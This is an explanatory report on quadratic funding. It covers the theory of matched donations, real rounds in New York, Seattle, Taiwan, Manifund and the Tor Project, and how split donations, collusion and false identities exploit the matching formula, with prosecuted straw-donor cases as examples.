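Taxpayers may also notice that their own donations push up the tax. Buterin and colleagues calculate what happens in a large population if everybody allows for this. Each person then subtracts their share of the tax from the value they place on another euro of funding. These deductions add up to about €1 across the population, so funding stops where another euro would bring €2 of benefit. Projects get too little money, though much more than they would from donations alone, and the shortfall is about the same for all of them.

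That calculation assumes that people who don't benefit from a project can give money against it. If they can't, a project that serves a small part of the population loses little funding, because most taxpayers can do nothing to reduce it. Donations against a project are also useful when it harms someone. Suppose the light keeps Eli awake, and another hour would do him 10 cents of harm instead of 10 cents of good. If people can only give in favour, the other four bring the total to 90 hours, but the efficient amount is now 80. If Eli can give money against the light, with the square root of his donation subtracted from the sum, he gives €1.25 and the street gets 80 hours. But people could also use such donations to defund a newspaper or a campaign they dislike, and Buterin and colleagues say that whether to allow them depends on the setting.

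### When the pool runs out

A sponsor with a fixed pool usually scales every match down by the same fraction, as in the last column of the table of projects. With $1,000 to cover $10,200 of matches, each project gets 9.8 per cent of its full match. Donors who expect this give less. If the street's sponsor pays only a quarter of each match, and everyone knows it, the donations change like this:

| | Ana gives | Ben gives | The others give, each | Match | Hours of light |
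|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | €40 | €0 | €0 | €0 | 40 |
| A quarter of the match | €26 | €7.47 | €0.34 | €14.28 | 49 |
| The full match | €16 | €9 | €1 | €72 | 100 |

With a quarter of the match, the street gets less than a sixth of the way from 40 hours to 100. Part of the sponsor's money replaces Ana's, because she gives €14 less than she would have alone.

Buterin and colleagues argued that a scaled-down matching pool still goes to roughly the right projects. When a project has many small donors and gets a fraction α of its match, funding stops where another dollar would yield roughly 1/α dollars of benefit. That figure is the same for every such project, so moving money between them would not increase the total benefit.

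Pasquini showed that the approximation fails when projects have different patterns of support. Suppose each donor to A, B and C gave the amount that was best for them, given a match of 9.8 per cent. By Pasquini's formula, another dollar would then bring $9.34 of benefit in A, $3.09 in C and $1 in B. Project A already gets 97 per cent of the pool, yet the $29 that goes to C would do about three times as much good in A. The mismatch grows as the pool gets smaller relative to the matches due, as the number of donors rises and as projects differ more in how evenly people support them.

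A fixed pool also makes projects compete for matching funds. With unlimited money, one more $1 donor would add $200 to A's match or $40 to C's. With a pool of $1,000, the same donor adds 57 cents to A's match or $3.79 to C's, and the other project's match falls by the same amount. The derivations by Buterin and colleagues and by Pasquini assume that donors ignore their effect on the scaling. A donor to A who ignored it would expect to add about $20 to A's match.

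Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, proposed that the organiser keep the donations for the next round and divide only the fixed pool, in proportion to each project's total under the full formula. Pasquini argues that this makes marginal benefits equal across projects if everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The proof adds up the condition for a best donation as if everybody gave to every project, but nobody would under this rule. Only the projects' relative totals affect the split, so someone who gives to every project could reduce all their donations in a way that leaves the split unchanged and keep the money saved. Once people give only to the projects they prefer, the result fails in general. With two projects, the marginal benefits are equal only if the projects get equal shares. Otherwise the project with the larger share should have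 received even more.

Donors may also be reluctant to accept the rule. With a pool of $1,000, B's donor would pay $100 and B would receive $9.52. Pasquini warns that a donation can add less to a project than it cost the donor. This can't happen under ordinary scaling, because the project always receives the donation itself.

The best evidence on how fast a pool runs out comes from Gitcoin, a blockchain platform where people donate cryptocurrency mainly to open-source software. Pasquini studied two of its rounds from late 2020. In the three main categories of the first round, the matches due under the formula reached about 12 to 20 times the pool. In the next round, which had nearly four times as many donors and smaller pools, they reached about 50 to 120 times the pool. During the first round, sponsors unexpectedly raised the pools in the main categories by a quarter, but the shortfall barely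 changed and donors did not give more. In three of the four categories, donations shrank as the shortfall grew, as the theory predicts, though people who give late in a round may differ from those who give early. Eighty per cent of donations were under about $10, and a pool runs out fastest when there are many small donations.

### Small budgets and missing information

If Ana can spare only €4 instead of €16, the others give slightly more to make up for it, but the street gets 78 hours instead of 100, however much money the sponsor has. Another hour would be worth €1.29 to the five of them together, but Ana can't pay for her part of it. The square root reduces the effect of differences in wealth but doesn't remove it. A $100 donor adds as much to the sum as ten $1 donors rather than a hundred. But if a euro matters twice as much to one household as to another that gets the same enjoyment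 from the light, the poorer household will give a quarter as much and add half as much to the sum.

The best donation also depends on what other people give. Suppose the other households give €16 and three times €1 as before, but Ben turns out not to care about the light and gives nothing instead of €9. The total is then 7² = €49, although the efficient amount without him is 70 hours. The others would have given more if they had known he would give nothing.

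Freitas and Maldonado worked out how much this matters when people know only how likely others are to want the project, and found that quadratic funding is efficient only in special cases, such as when nobody's best donation depends on anybody else's. This happens if the hours of light must quadruple, rather than double as on the street, before the next hour is worth half as much. An organiser could check this by seeing whether donors change what they give when they learn about other donations.

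They also simulated populations of up to 200 in which each person was equally likely to be keen on a project or half as keen. For comparison, they imagined a planner who knows these odds but nothing about any individual, and who picks the amount that is best on average. The result depended on how quickly the value of extra funding fell:

| Each time funding doubles, the next euro is worth | Loss under quadratic funding in a large group, compared with the planner's |
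|---|---|
| 84% of what it was | about a quarter |
| 50% (as on the street) | about the same |
| 35% | nearly four times as much |

A sponsor in the last row would do better by guessing. Freitas and Maldonado note that the literature often uses that rate for private consumption, but it is unknown whether it applies to public goods. In groups of two, the loss was usually much smaller than the planner's, because one person's information matters more in a small group. Under the assumption made for the street, the loss under quadratic funding settles at a positive amount however many people join. This is a surprising contrast with quadratic voting, where Lalley and Weyl found that uncertainty about other voters does almost no harm in a large electorate.

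Organisers can help donors by publishing running totals, and Buterin and colleagues suggest calculators that show donors what a little more money would add. They also suggest letting people change or withdraw donations until a deadline, because the theory fails for projects that need a minimum sum. A €500 lamp is useless if only €400 is raised, so nobody wants to give unless they expect others to. With withdrawals allowed, a quadratic funding drive would work partly like a threshold pledge.

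Even when donors are well informed, the derivation relies on them responding to the size of the match. On the street, each extra euro from Ana brings €1.50 from the sponsor, and each extra euro from Dev brings €9. An experiment on ordinary matching suggests that people may not respond to such differences. Karlan and List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* reports the results of mailing appeals to over 50,000 previous donors to a non-profit organisation. Offering a match increased the share of people who gave and the money raised per letter, but matches of $2 or $3 for every dollar did no better than a match of $1. If donors to quadratic funding also notice only that there is a match, their donations will not measure their marginal benefits, and the total will be efficient only by chance. But a fixed rate printed on a letter is much simpler than a match that changes with every donation,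 so donors to a quadratic round could be either more or less responsive.

### Donors who care about one another

Caring about neighbours increases funding for public goods when people simply donate, but with a full quadratic match it can lead to too much funding. Suppose each household values a neighbour's benefit at a fifth of its own. Without a match, Ana would buy 52 hours instead of 40. With a full match, the street would get 180 hours instead of 100, and the last hour would be worth only 56 cents to the five households combined. Dev and the other light users would each give over €4 instead of €1, and the sponsor's bill would rise from €72 to €141.

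*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that this happens in general, with one change to the derivation. Each donor's share of the sum of square roots now equals their own marginal benefit plus part of other people's. The shares still add up to one, so the marginal benefits that people get for themselves add up to less than one, which means the project has received too much money. The formula already rewards donors as if they took everyone's benefit into account, so if they really do, it counts twice. The excess grows with the size of the group. A hundred neighbours who cared this much about one another would get about 21 times the efficient amount.

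Whether this is a mistake depends on what counts as a benefit. Miller and colleagues leave out Ana's pleasure in Dev's having light, a common choice in economics that avoids counting Dev's benefit twice. If her pleasure counts, 180 hours is the right amount, and the theorem shows only that friends value a project more than strangers do. That defence is weaker when the sympathy comes from advertising or when donors give to please somebody.

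When the matching pool is fixed, excess matching for one group reduces the money for other projects. In an example by Miller and colleagues, one project would benefit two people and a second would benefit one, so the first deserves more. But the single beneficiary has friends who donate on their behalf. If seven friends do so and every donor gives $1, the matches due are $2 for the first project and $56 for the second, which gets 97 per cent of the pool. Its share approaches 100 per cent as the number of friends grows.

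Miller and colleagues list earlier theory, simulations and platform data on quadratic funding, but no laboratory tests, and their own test is a simulation. It had 25 artificial donors in five groups, one project and no limit on the match. They varied how much the donors cared about one another and ran 50 trials at each setting. Quadratic funding came close to the optimum when the donors cared very little about others, and a formula that discounts donations from people in the same groups did better across the whole range. Because there was only one project, the simulation couldn't show how much donors who care about one another harm other people's projects.

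Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had run funding rounds on Gitcoin, and six complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. Several called it a popularity contest, in which donors picked names they knew and good marketing could beat good work. Popularity and usefulness often go together, though, and eight people's impressions aren't enough to separate them. One of the six said a heavily promoted project could win once or twice, but donors dropped it if it didn't deliver.

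## Quadratic funding and small-donor matching in practice

Cities were matching small donations to election campaigns decades before anyone wrote down the quadratic funding formula. They did it so that a candidate with many small donors could compete with one who had a few rich ones. New York City began in 1988, and its programme handles far more money than any quadratic funding round outside blockchains has.

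### Eight dollars for one

New York's council set up the programme after a series of bribery scandals. *Public Matching Funds in New York City* (Zeger 2021) describes how the city raised the matching rate over the years while matching less of each gift. The rate started at one for one on gifts of up to $1,000, then rose to four for one up to $250 and six for one up to $175. In 2018 voters approved the present rate of eight for one. The city now matches the first $250 that a resident gives to a candidate for mayor or another citywide office, and the first $175 for the council and the borough presidencies. A resident who gives a mayoral candidate $250 therefore brings in $2,000 of public money, the same amount as one who gives $2,000.

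Candidates who choose to join accept limits on gifts and spending, take no money from corporations, and must show some support before the city pays them. A council candidate needs at least $5,000 from city residents and 75 contributions from the district.

For the 2025 elections the city paid about $83 million to candidates who had raised $29 million themselves, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board (2025). Zohran Mamdani, who won the race for mayor, raised $4.0 million and received $12.8 million from the city. Andrew Cuomo, his closest rival, raised $5.4 million but received $7.1 million, in part because more of his money came in large gifts. About 94 per cent of Mamdani's donors gave $250 or less in total, compared with 58 per cent of Cuomo's.

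In New York the hundredth donor brings in as much public money as the first. Quadratic funding makes the match on each gift depend on the other gifts too, which changes the sums a great deal:

| People who each give $100 | New York's match for a mayoral candidate | Full quadratic match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $0 |
| 9 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| 100 | $80,000 | $990,000 |

The rules agree at nine donors because n equal donations earn a quadratic match of n − 1 dollars for every dollar given.

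Zeger wanted New York to adopt the quadratic formula for campaigns, arguing that the council's reforms had all tried to reward the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. The city could not afford the full matches. Mamdani's campaign received 52,000 small donations, according to NYC Votes' *NYC Made History*. If 52,000 people had each given $50, the city would have owed the campaign about $135 billion under the formula.

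A fixed quadratic pool would limit the cost but divide the money much more unevenly than New York's rule. If one of two candidates has twice as many donors as the other and every donor gives the same amount, New York's rule splits the public money 67 to 33, while a quadratic pool would split it 80 to 20. New York also limits what each campaign can receive. Twenty-one council candidates, some of them running against each other, got exactly $202,667 for the 2025 primary, evidently the maximum.

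Matching funds do not limit spending by people outside the programme. Independent groups spent a record $83 million on the 2025 elections, about as much as the city paid out in matching funds. The NYC Campaign Finance Board (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the money these groups spent in support of candidates backed candidates who lost. Outside money therefore doesn't guarantee a win, though the losers might have done worse without it.

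Successful candidates can also leave a matching programme. Donaldson and McDonough (2026) reported in *Mamdani raises $304,000 in first reelection filing* that Mamdani, the biggest recipient of 2025, plans to opt out in 2029 after bringing in large contributions. Susan Lerner, who runs the open-government group Common Cause New York, called the decision rash in *Common Cause NY Calls on Mamdani to Reconsider Foregoing Matching Funds* (2026). The match is worth most to candidates with many supporters but few wealthy ones, and winning office can attract wealthy donors.

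### Vouchers, and the gifts they replace

Under a matching scheme, only people who can afford to donate can direct public money. Seattle has avoided this since 2017 by sending each registered voter four $25 vouchers in every regular city election. Voters can give them to any participating candidate. A property tax funds the program and initially cost the average homeowner about $8 a year.

Most Seattle residents don't use their vouchers. In 2025 the city mailed about 517,000 sets, and 45,773 residents, or roughly 9 per cent, returned at least one voucher, up from 4 per cent in 2017. Candidates received $3.7 million, and every winner had joined the program, according to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*.

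Opponents argued mainly from low use when the tax came up for renewal that August (Cohen, 2025, *Seattle Democracy Voucher program up for renewal on August ballot*). Voters renewed it anyway, at $4.5 million a year for ten years. Renewal was ahead by 17 percentage points three days after the vote (Sundberg, 2025, *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing*).

The opponents' concern about cost was reasonable. From 2020 to 2025 the city spent about 72 cents on staff, mailing, outreach and other running costs for every dollar that reached a candidate. Much of that money goes toward reaching people who don't use their vouchers, so the running cost per dollar given to candidates would fall if more people used them.

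Vouchers may also replace gifts that people would have made anyway. Papich's *The Cost of Public Financing* compared changes in contributions in Seattle with those in places without vouchers. It estimated that each dollar the city spent on vouchers reduced private giving by $0.29, so $100 in vouchers added about $71 to campaigns. Two older studies had found similar effects on charity, with each extra dollar of government transfers reducing people's gifts by about 28 and 30 cents. In Seattle, total contributions rose by 133 per cent and those of $100 or less rose by 174 per cent, while contributions above $250 fell by 63 per cent.

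The fall in large gifts was partly deliberate. Candidates who take vouchers may not accept more than $250 from one person, or $500 if running for mayor, and the city lowered the limit for everyone else from $700 to $500. So part of the 29 cents probably comes from donors who wanted to give more but were no longer allowed to. Papich counts that money as a loss, though the scheme's designers consider it a success.

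Because only Seattle had vouchers, something else that happened there at the same time could have affected the estimates. Griffith and Noonen, in *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, used comparison cities in Washington and California and found a smaller rise in total contributions, of between 62 and 100 per cent. The studies also differ on whether vouchers increase the number of candidates. Griffith and Noonen found that they do, according to the University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022), but Papich could not establish an effect.

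Quadratic funding probably also displaces some private giving. In the street lamp example, the five households gave €12 less in total once the sponsor offered the full €72 match, a loss of about 17 cents per euro of match. A real sponsor can measure how much its pool adds to total funding only by comparing the round with similar projects that had no match, as the Seattle studies did with cities.

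### Small rounds in ordinary money

Gitcoin, a blockchain platform, helped bring the formula to people who had never used a blockchain. In April 2020 it matched donations to five small businesses in downtown Boulder, Colorado, that were struggling because of the pandemic. Gitcoin and local philanthropists funded the matching pool, and the businesses received over $40,000 in total. Zeger called the pilot a success, but shops sell private goods, so helping them is a public good only to the extent that other people benefit from a lively town centre. Split, Croatia, and Oakland, California, have also held city rounds, but with blockchain tools.

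FundOSS supported a clearer public good, free software that anyone can use. Gitcoin ran it in 2021 with Open Source Collective, a nonprofit that handles money for software projects. According to Open Collective's *FundOSS*, the campaign raised almost $95,000 for 55 projects, and some $1 donations brought in as much as $150 in matching funds. Nearly four-fifths of the money came from three contributions of about $25,000 each, one from a grant fund, one from a group called Ethereum Community and one from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Kain Warwick. Although donors used ordinary software to divide the pool, much of it came from blockchain wealth.

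The organisers then paused to improve the system and promised quarterly rounds in 2024 or early 2025. FundOSS's *Platform Campaign* sought money to finish a new version, with easier payment in ordinary currency and tools to draw attention to lesser-known projects. In December 2025 the FundOSS account received $20. Its latest expense was $18.68 to reactivate its web address, which left a balance of $4.38. Each quadratic round needs a new sponsor, and the people who enjoyed the free software had no more reason to fund the next pool than to fund the software itself.

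In Japan, a community called DigDAO built a site where people could donate in yen by credit card. DigDAO grew out of a study group on blockchain services at the government's Digital Agency, according to Fracton's *Contribution to DigDAO*. The civic technology group Code for Japan announced the quadratic funding trial in July 2024 (nishio, 2024, *Code for Japan experiments with Quadratic Funding for grant distribution*). Eighteen projects took part. The round was worth only about $800, which was enough to test the software but too small to show much about how donors behave when the match is substantial.

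According to *Digital Public Goods QF Experiments in the Government*, an automatic summary of a panel discussion, an official in the Tokyo ward of Shibuya asked for a quadratic funding budget, but the ward refused. The official hoped to try again once more people had heard of the idea.

### Taiwan's prizes

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then under Audrey Tang, ran the largest of these trials. In the autumn of 2022 it called for proposals that used communications technology to solve social problems, and 970 arrived within two months. The contest then went through three cuts:

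| Teams left | What decided the cut | Prize for each team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Two rounds of review by 30 experts | NT$100,000 |
| 50 | How well the service worked, and plans for running it and raising money | NT$300,000 |
| 20 | Half the quadratic result, half the team's plans and results so far | NT$1 million, then up to NT$4 million more |

The details of the first cut come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「公益創新・徵案100」徵案結果報告* (2023), and the rest come from its later slides, *公益創新．徵案100* (2024). When fundraising opened in the late summer of 2023, the ministry sent the 50 teams to three crowdfunding companies that Taiwanese donors already knew, WaBay, flyingV and Zeczec (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The cooperative quadratic funding platforms of “Innovations Benefit Society”*), instead of building a donation site. The platforms brought in about NT$9.5 million (roughly US$300,000)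 from more than 7,700 contributions, and companies and foundations gave over NT$12 million more.

This was quite different from the formula that Buterin and colleagues proposed, under which every extra dollar raises the match a little. Taiwan's prizes came in fixed steps, so another donor could help a team only by getting it into the last 20 or, later, by strengthening its case for a bigger prize. Donations worked more like votes that people paid to cast, and they counted for half the score at the last cut, after reviewers had already removed 920 of the 970 proposals. According to the panel summary, Taiwan used the fixed steps together with caps to stop the money from concentrating on one project.

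The rules also protected the ministry from embarrassment. If the match had followed the formula, one team with a loyal following might have taken most of the budget, and a minister would have had to defend that result. Under the rules as written, the crowd could at worst put a weak team into the final 20.

Many recipients were businesses; of the first 100 teams, 62 were companies, 45 of them start-ups. The winners listed in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *公益創新．徵案100-第四階段20案審查結果名單* include a phone app that reads pedestrian signals, a system for getting food-bank goods to remote areas before they expire, and robots that guide blind and elderly people indoors. Such services can do a lot of good, but a firm could also charge for them. Some backers on a crowdfunding site may also be buying a product, and the slides group them with donors. The ministry's plans for 2024 covered publicity, business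 contacts and further assessment of the winners, but no second call.

### Four projects and two-thirds of the match

In August 2024 Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, combined vouchers with quadratic matching. An anonymous donor had offered $200,000 for projects that serve effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. Under the rules in Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, participants gave away half of the money and the other half formed the matching pool. Anyone in the community could claim $100 to give, plus $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, for a maximum of $800. These signs included running a local group, working for an EA organisation and having an older Manifund account. People could also add their own money and give to projects they worked on.

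Some invited groups worried about the donor. In the comments on Manifund's launch post, one organiser objected that recipients could not check a donor whose name only Manifund knew. Manifund replied that the donor was a committed, long-standing member. Others thought the sums were too small to justify much checking.

About 340 people took part. The payment ledger kept by Manifund records how it divided $99,230 of matching money among 54 projects:

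| Project | Match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $24,628 | 25% |
| Act I, research on groups of AI systems and people talking together | $14,830 | 15% |
| Connect For Animals, a site for opponents of factory farming | $14,216 | 14% |
| New Roots Institute, which trains young campaigners against factory farming | $10,071 | 10% |
| The other 50 projects | $35,485 | 36% |

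The fifth-largest match was only $3,133, and half of the projects got less than $500.

Squaring accounts for a good part of the gap. Manifund made each project's match proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so the square root of each payment shows the relative size of that sum. By this calculation, the top four projects had 30 per cent of the total of these sums and received 64 per cent of the money. If every donation had been the same size, the four would have attracted 30 per cent of the donations, and a match proportional to donations would have given them 30 per cent of the pool.

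It is harder to tell why these four were ahead. Broad support is the most charitable explanation and a plausible one for Lightcone, since Manifund had asked people to reward projects that had helped them and many EA members read LessWrong. But larger gifts would have the same effect. If two projects had the same number of donors but one project's donors each gave four times as much, that project would get four times the match, and Manifund had given its most involved members up to eight times as much to spend as a newcomer.

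A small organised group could benefit from this. Twenty staff and friends who each put $400 into their own project would earn it four times the match of a project to which forty strangers each gave $25. As far as one participant could see, most people with a project on the list gave their own project nothing and a few gave it everything. The ledger records what each project received but not the number or size of the gifts, so it is consistent with all of these explanations. A list of gifts by project would distinguish between them. The account has not paid for a second round in the two years since.

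### A round that published its donors

The Tor Project, the nonprofit behind the Tor anonymity network, did publish its donor numbers. Its 2026 round is a borderline case because donors paid in Bitcoin, Monero and other cryptocurrencies, and the Ethereum Foundation and several cryptocurrency companies helped pay for the match. But the organiser was an ordinary charity, and the ten recipients make tools for private communication and getting round censorship. Some had lost grants in 2025 after a policy shift, and Tor wanted to see whether many small donors could make them less dependent on a few big ones.

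According to the Tor Project's *Funding internet freedom together*, 580 people gave $26,945, and the match added $174,536. The published figures make it possible to work out how other rules would have divided the same pool:

| | Share of donors | Share of the money donated | Share under the formula | Share of the match paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion Browser | 31% | 44% | 63% | 57% |
| Unredacted | 21% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
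| Osservatorio Nessuno | 14% | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| The other seven | 34% | 26% | 7% | 16% |

The second column shows what a plain match would have paid. It would also have favoured Onion Browser, which lets people use Tor on iPhones, but by much less than the quadratic formula did. The seven smallest projects would have received almost four times as much as they did under the formula. These figures assume that donors would have given the same sums under a plain match. They might not have, since Tor advertised the round by telling people how far a single dollar could go.

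The formula rewarded projects for having many donors. Miaan Group raised $2,628 from 23 donors and Osservatorio Nessuno raised $2,894 from 84. A plain match would have given them almost the same amount, but the formula gave Osservatorio Nessuno about six times as much as Miaan Group. Onion Browser's lead was also mostly due to its number of donors. Its donors gave more on average than those of most other projects ($62, compared with $41 for Unredacted), but if every gift had been the same size, the formula would still have given it 54 per cent of the matching funds.

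Onion Browser's 190 donors may not show that it needed the money most. Tor concluded that better-known projects started with an advantage and gained disproportionately from their existing audiences. Gitcoin's organisers made the same complaint to Miller and colleagues, and here the organiser's own figures support it. An app that people use every day already has supporters to ask for donations, while a group that documents censorship for researchers may do as much good but have few users to ask. The smaller projects did gain followers, and several told Tor that new people had contacted them.

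Tor softened the result by raising the minimum payment to $5,000 per project, donations included. Seven of the ten projects needed extra money to reach the minimum, which took about $16,000 of the match from the three leaders. This seems fair to small organisations that had put work into the campaign, but it removes the incentive that quadratic funding is meant to provide. Paskoocheh's supporters gave $390 and Miaan Group's gave $2,628, yet both projects ended up with exactly $5,000. Another $100 in donations to Miaan Group would have cut its match by $100 and left more of the pool for the leaders. Donors who knew about the minimum in advance would do better to give nothing to a project that was sure to fall below it.

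An upper limit does less harm of this kind because it affects only projects that already have plenty of support. But once a project reaches the limit, further gifts to it are not matched, as happens to New York candidates who have received their maximum. Organisers who want a more even split could also match in proportion to the number of donors rather than its square. In Tor's round, that would have given Onion Browser 31 per cent and the seven smallest projects 34 per cent, without a floor. But sponsors would then also match gifts to projects with a single donor, even if those projects benefit nobody else.

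Running the round took 15 per cent of the money raised. Tor found it laborious to convert several currencies, take donations without exposing the donors and calculate the matches. It also delayed the results until it had checked the numbers. A plain match avoids some of that work. New York's staff audit each candidate, but they can calculate one donor's match without knowing about other donors.

The Tor, FundOSS and Manifund accounts don't compare their outcomes with what a panel of experts would have chosen, so a 63 per cent share for one project might reflect a good project that grant-makers had missed or a mistake they would have avoided. A sponsor could test this with little extra work by asking a few specialists, before a round opens, to divide the same pool among the same projects and seal their answer. A year later, other specialists could judge which split had done more good. Taiwan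 already had most of what it needed for the first step, because reviewers and donors both scored the same 50 teams. Publishing both sets of scores would show how often the crowd and the experts disagreed, and which teams won only because of the crowd.

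## Collusion, split donations and false identities

A long list of donors is evidence of broad support only if the donors are separate people giving their own money. Quadratic funding gives a project more money for a hundred gifts of $1 than for one gift of $100, so a donor with $100 can raise the project's funding by posing as a hundred people. Any rule that gives many small contributions more weight than a single large one of the same total creates the same incentive.

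### What splitting is worth

In the earlier comparison of three projects, B's only donor gave $100 and brought in no match. Suppose the donor opens n accounts and gives an equal part of the $100 from each. The match before scaling is then

$$\left(n\sqrt{\frac{100}{n}}\right)^2 - 100 = 100(n-1)$$

Splitting the $100 donation between two accounts earns project B a match of $100, ten accounts earn $900 and a hundred earn $9,900. With a hundred accounts, B's records look exactly like those of A, which had a hundred real donors. When matches are scaled to fit a $1,000 pool, this split raises B's match from nothing to $493 and lowers A's from $971 to $493. A donor who also runs B gets the original $100 back.

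In quadratic voting, 100 credits buy 10 votes on one issue. A voter who splits those credits equally over k identities gets 10√k votes, which is 20 votes with four identities and 50 with twenty-five. If the organiser gives each identity 100 credits, a voter with four identities gets 40 votes, the same fourfold gain as voting four times in an ordinary election.

Charging a fee for each account makes splitting votes between accounts more expensive but still worthwhile. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Concave is the New Linear* for blockchain organisations, where anyone can open accounts freely. Suppose v votes cost v² euros and opening an account costs €1. An honest voter with €10,000 can buy about 100 votes. A cheat with the same budget does best by opening 5,000 accounts and casting one vote from each. A fee of €100 cuts the cheat's total to 500 votes, which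 is still about five times the honest voter's, and it would also keep out most people who want to cast only a vote or two.

### Trading support

Real people can get the same gain by cooperating. Suppose Mara cares only about the library and Omar only about the cycle path, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each casts 10 votes for their own cause. If they agree to spend 50 credits on each cause, each cause gets 7.07 votes from each of them, or 14.14 in total. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that this even split is the best such a pair can do, and that it multiplies each voter's influence by the square root of 2. If ten people with ten different causes did the same, each cause would get 31.6 votes, as many as one person would get by splitting 100 credits over ten identities.

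Omar's votes for the library then don't reflect whether he wants it. A third resident who cares just as much about the swimming pool, but knows nobody to trade with, has 10 votes to the pair's 14.

Swapping donations can bring in even more matching money. Suppose two projects each have twenty supporters who give $10 each, so each project's full match is $3,800. If every supporter also gives $1 to the other project, each match rises to $6,710. Before Manifund's 2024 round for effective altruism projects, one commenter guessed that most people would see this kind of swap as fine. Another had assumed it was allowed, at least between people who cared somewhat about each other's charities.

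Partners in a pact have a reason to cheat one another. If Mara breaks her promise and spends all 100 credits on the library while Omar keeps his, the library gets 17.1 votes. The same incentive weakens rings of donors. If twenty people each give $100 to a sham project, the sponsor pays a tenth of the full match, and they divide the proceeds equally, each gets $290 back, a gain of $190. But a member who secretly gives nothing still gets $266, all of it profit. One person with twenty accounts has no partners who could cheat and keeps the whole $3,800 match, which makes false identities a more serious threat than collusion.

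Weyl estimated how large a ring of colluding voters would have to be to do damage when people buy votes with money. Members take account of one another's gains, so if they all care equally, each member of a ring of five buys five times as many votes as they would alone. In a calculation based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, a ring of between three and seven very committed people was enough if they kept their word and nobody else reacted. When he allowed for members' temptation to back out, the ring needed nearly 100 people, which he thought might be too many to hide from the authorities. The estimates are approximate, and hiding matters only if the pact is illegal, since a union or a church can organise a hundred people in public.

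### Forty names on a list

Suppose forty accounts each give €25 to a community garden, which entitles it to a full match of €39,000. One person might control all forty accounts, the garden's owner might have paid forty acquaintances to donate, or the allotment society might have swapped donations with the football club. An organiser might also have spent a month knocking on doors and persuaded forty neighbours that the garden was a good idea.

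Split donations and false identities are fraud, since one person supplies the money and uses other names to hide that. Swapped donations are harder to judge, because the donors are real and spend their own money, but they give in exchange for support for something else. Going door to door to find donors is what quadratic funding is supposed to encourage. All four can produce the same list of forty €25 donations, and the matching formula uses only those amounts. To treat them differently, an organiser needs to know whose money it was and why people gave it.

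Even that may not be enough, because a campaign can mislead real people. In a discussion of *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, his proposal for limiting collusion, Buterin accepted that two conspirators could each persuade innocent strangers to support a worthless project. He thought that probably no funding rule could distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that has tricked them into thinking it does. He suggested refunding part of each donation years later, depending on how many people by then thought the project had been a good idea.

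### Straw donors in New York

New York City's matching programme does not use a quadratic formula, but it also rewards splitting because it matches only the first $250 that a resident gives to a mayoral candidate. The table shows the effect of splitting $2,000.

| How the $2,000 arrives | New York's match | Full quadratic match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gift of $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 8 gifts of $250 | $16,000 | $14,000 |
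| 20 gifts of $100 | $16,000 | $38,000 |
| 200 gifts of $10 | $16,000 | $398,000 |

In New York, splitting a donation into gifts smaller than $250 adds nothing to the match, whereas under the quadratic formula the match keeps growing with each further split. People have still stolen New York's matching funds, usually through straw donors, who give in their own names with somebody else's money.

Erden Arkan, who owns a Brooklyn construction company, held a fundraiser for Eric Adams's 2021 mayoral campaign at which ten employees gave between $1,200 and $1,500 each, and he later paid them back (Newsday, 2025). Ten such gifts could attract up to $20,000 in public money, ten times what Arkan could have attracted alone. He pleaded guilty, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, a $9,500 fine and $18,000 in restitution to the city's Campaign Finance Board (Newsday, 2025).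 Adams denied wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed the charges against him at the Justice Department's request.

Dwayne Montgomery, a former police inspector, admitted to doing the same thing on a smaller scale. The City (2024) reported that he sent someone $260 through a payment app and that this person then gave $260 to the Adams campaign. Prosecutors said that Montgomery's relative Shamsuddin Riza bought eight $400 money orders and submitted them as gifts from other people. The board refused to match them. Riza later pleaded guilty too, according to The Hill.

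Others invented donors or used people's names without permission. Erlene King, treasurer for a candidate for Brooklyn borough president in 2021, used straw donors and stolen identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Campaign Treasurer for Candidate for Brooklyn Borough President Pleads Guilty*. Meeting the programme's minimum would have brought the campaign at least $400,000, but the board spotted the fictitious records and paid nothing. Angela Aquino, who ran for public advocate in 2025, needed $125,000 from at least 500 people to qualify for $1 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Candidate for New York City Public Advocate Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud* (2026), she deposited cash in the campaign's account, used falsified donor cards to document it, and moved money out of the account and back in to make the deposits look larger.

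In an earlier case, an undercover FBI agent sought to give a candidate more than the legal limit of $4,950. Oliver Pan, a fundraiser, took $16,000 in cash from the agent and used it to repay straw donors, who had each signed a form stating that the money was their own. Jenny Hou, the campaign's treasurer, taught a volunteer to imitate donors' handwriting. A jury convicted both in 2013 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Campaign Treasurer And Fundraiser Found Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*), and an appeals court later upheld the verdicts, according to Newsday.

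These cases prove that people will fake small donors to win public money, but not how often it happens. Many of those caught had left evidence, such as app payments, a run of identical money orders or forged cards. An employer who repays ten employees in cash leaves much less. New York has auditors, signed donor cards and prosecutors who can seek prison sentences. A charity running a quadratic funding round usually has none of these, and its match on a small gift can be far more generous than eight to one.

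### Checking who people are

Identity checks are the most necessary defence, because no matching formula can make up for unlimited accounts. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting* lists email, phone and government ID as ways to confirm that each voter is unique. These checks differ greatly in strength, since a person can open a new email address in minutes but would struggle to get a second passport.

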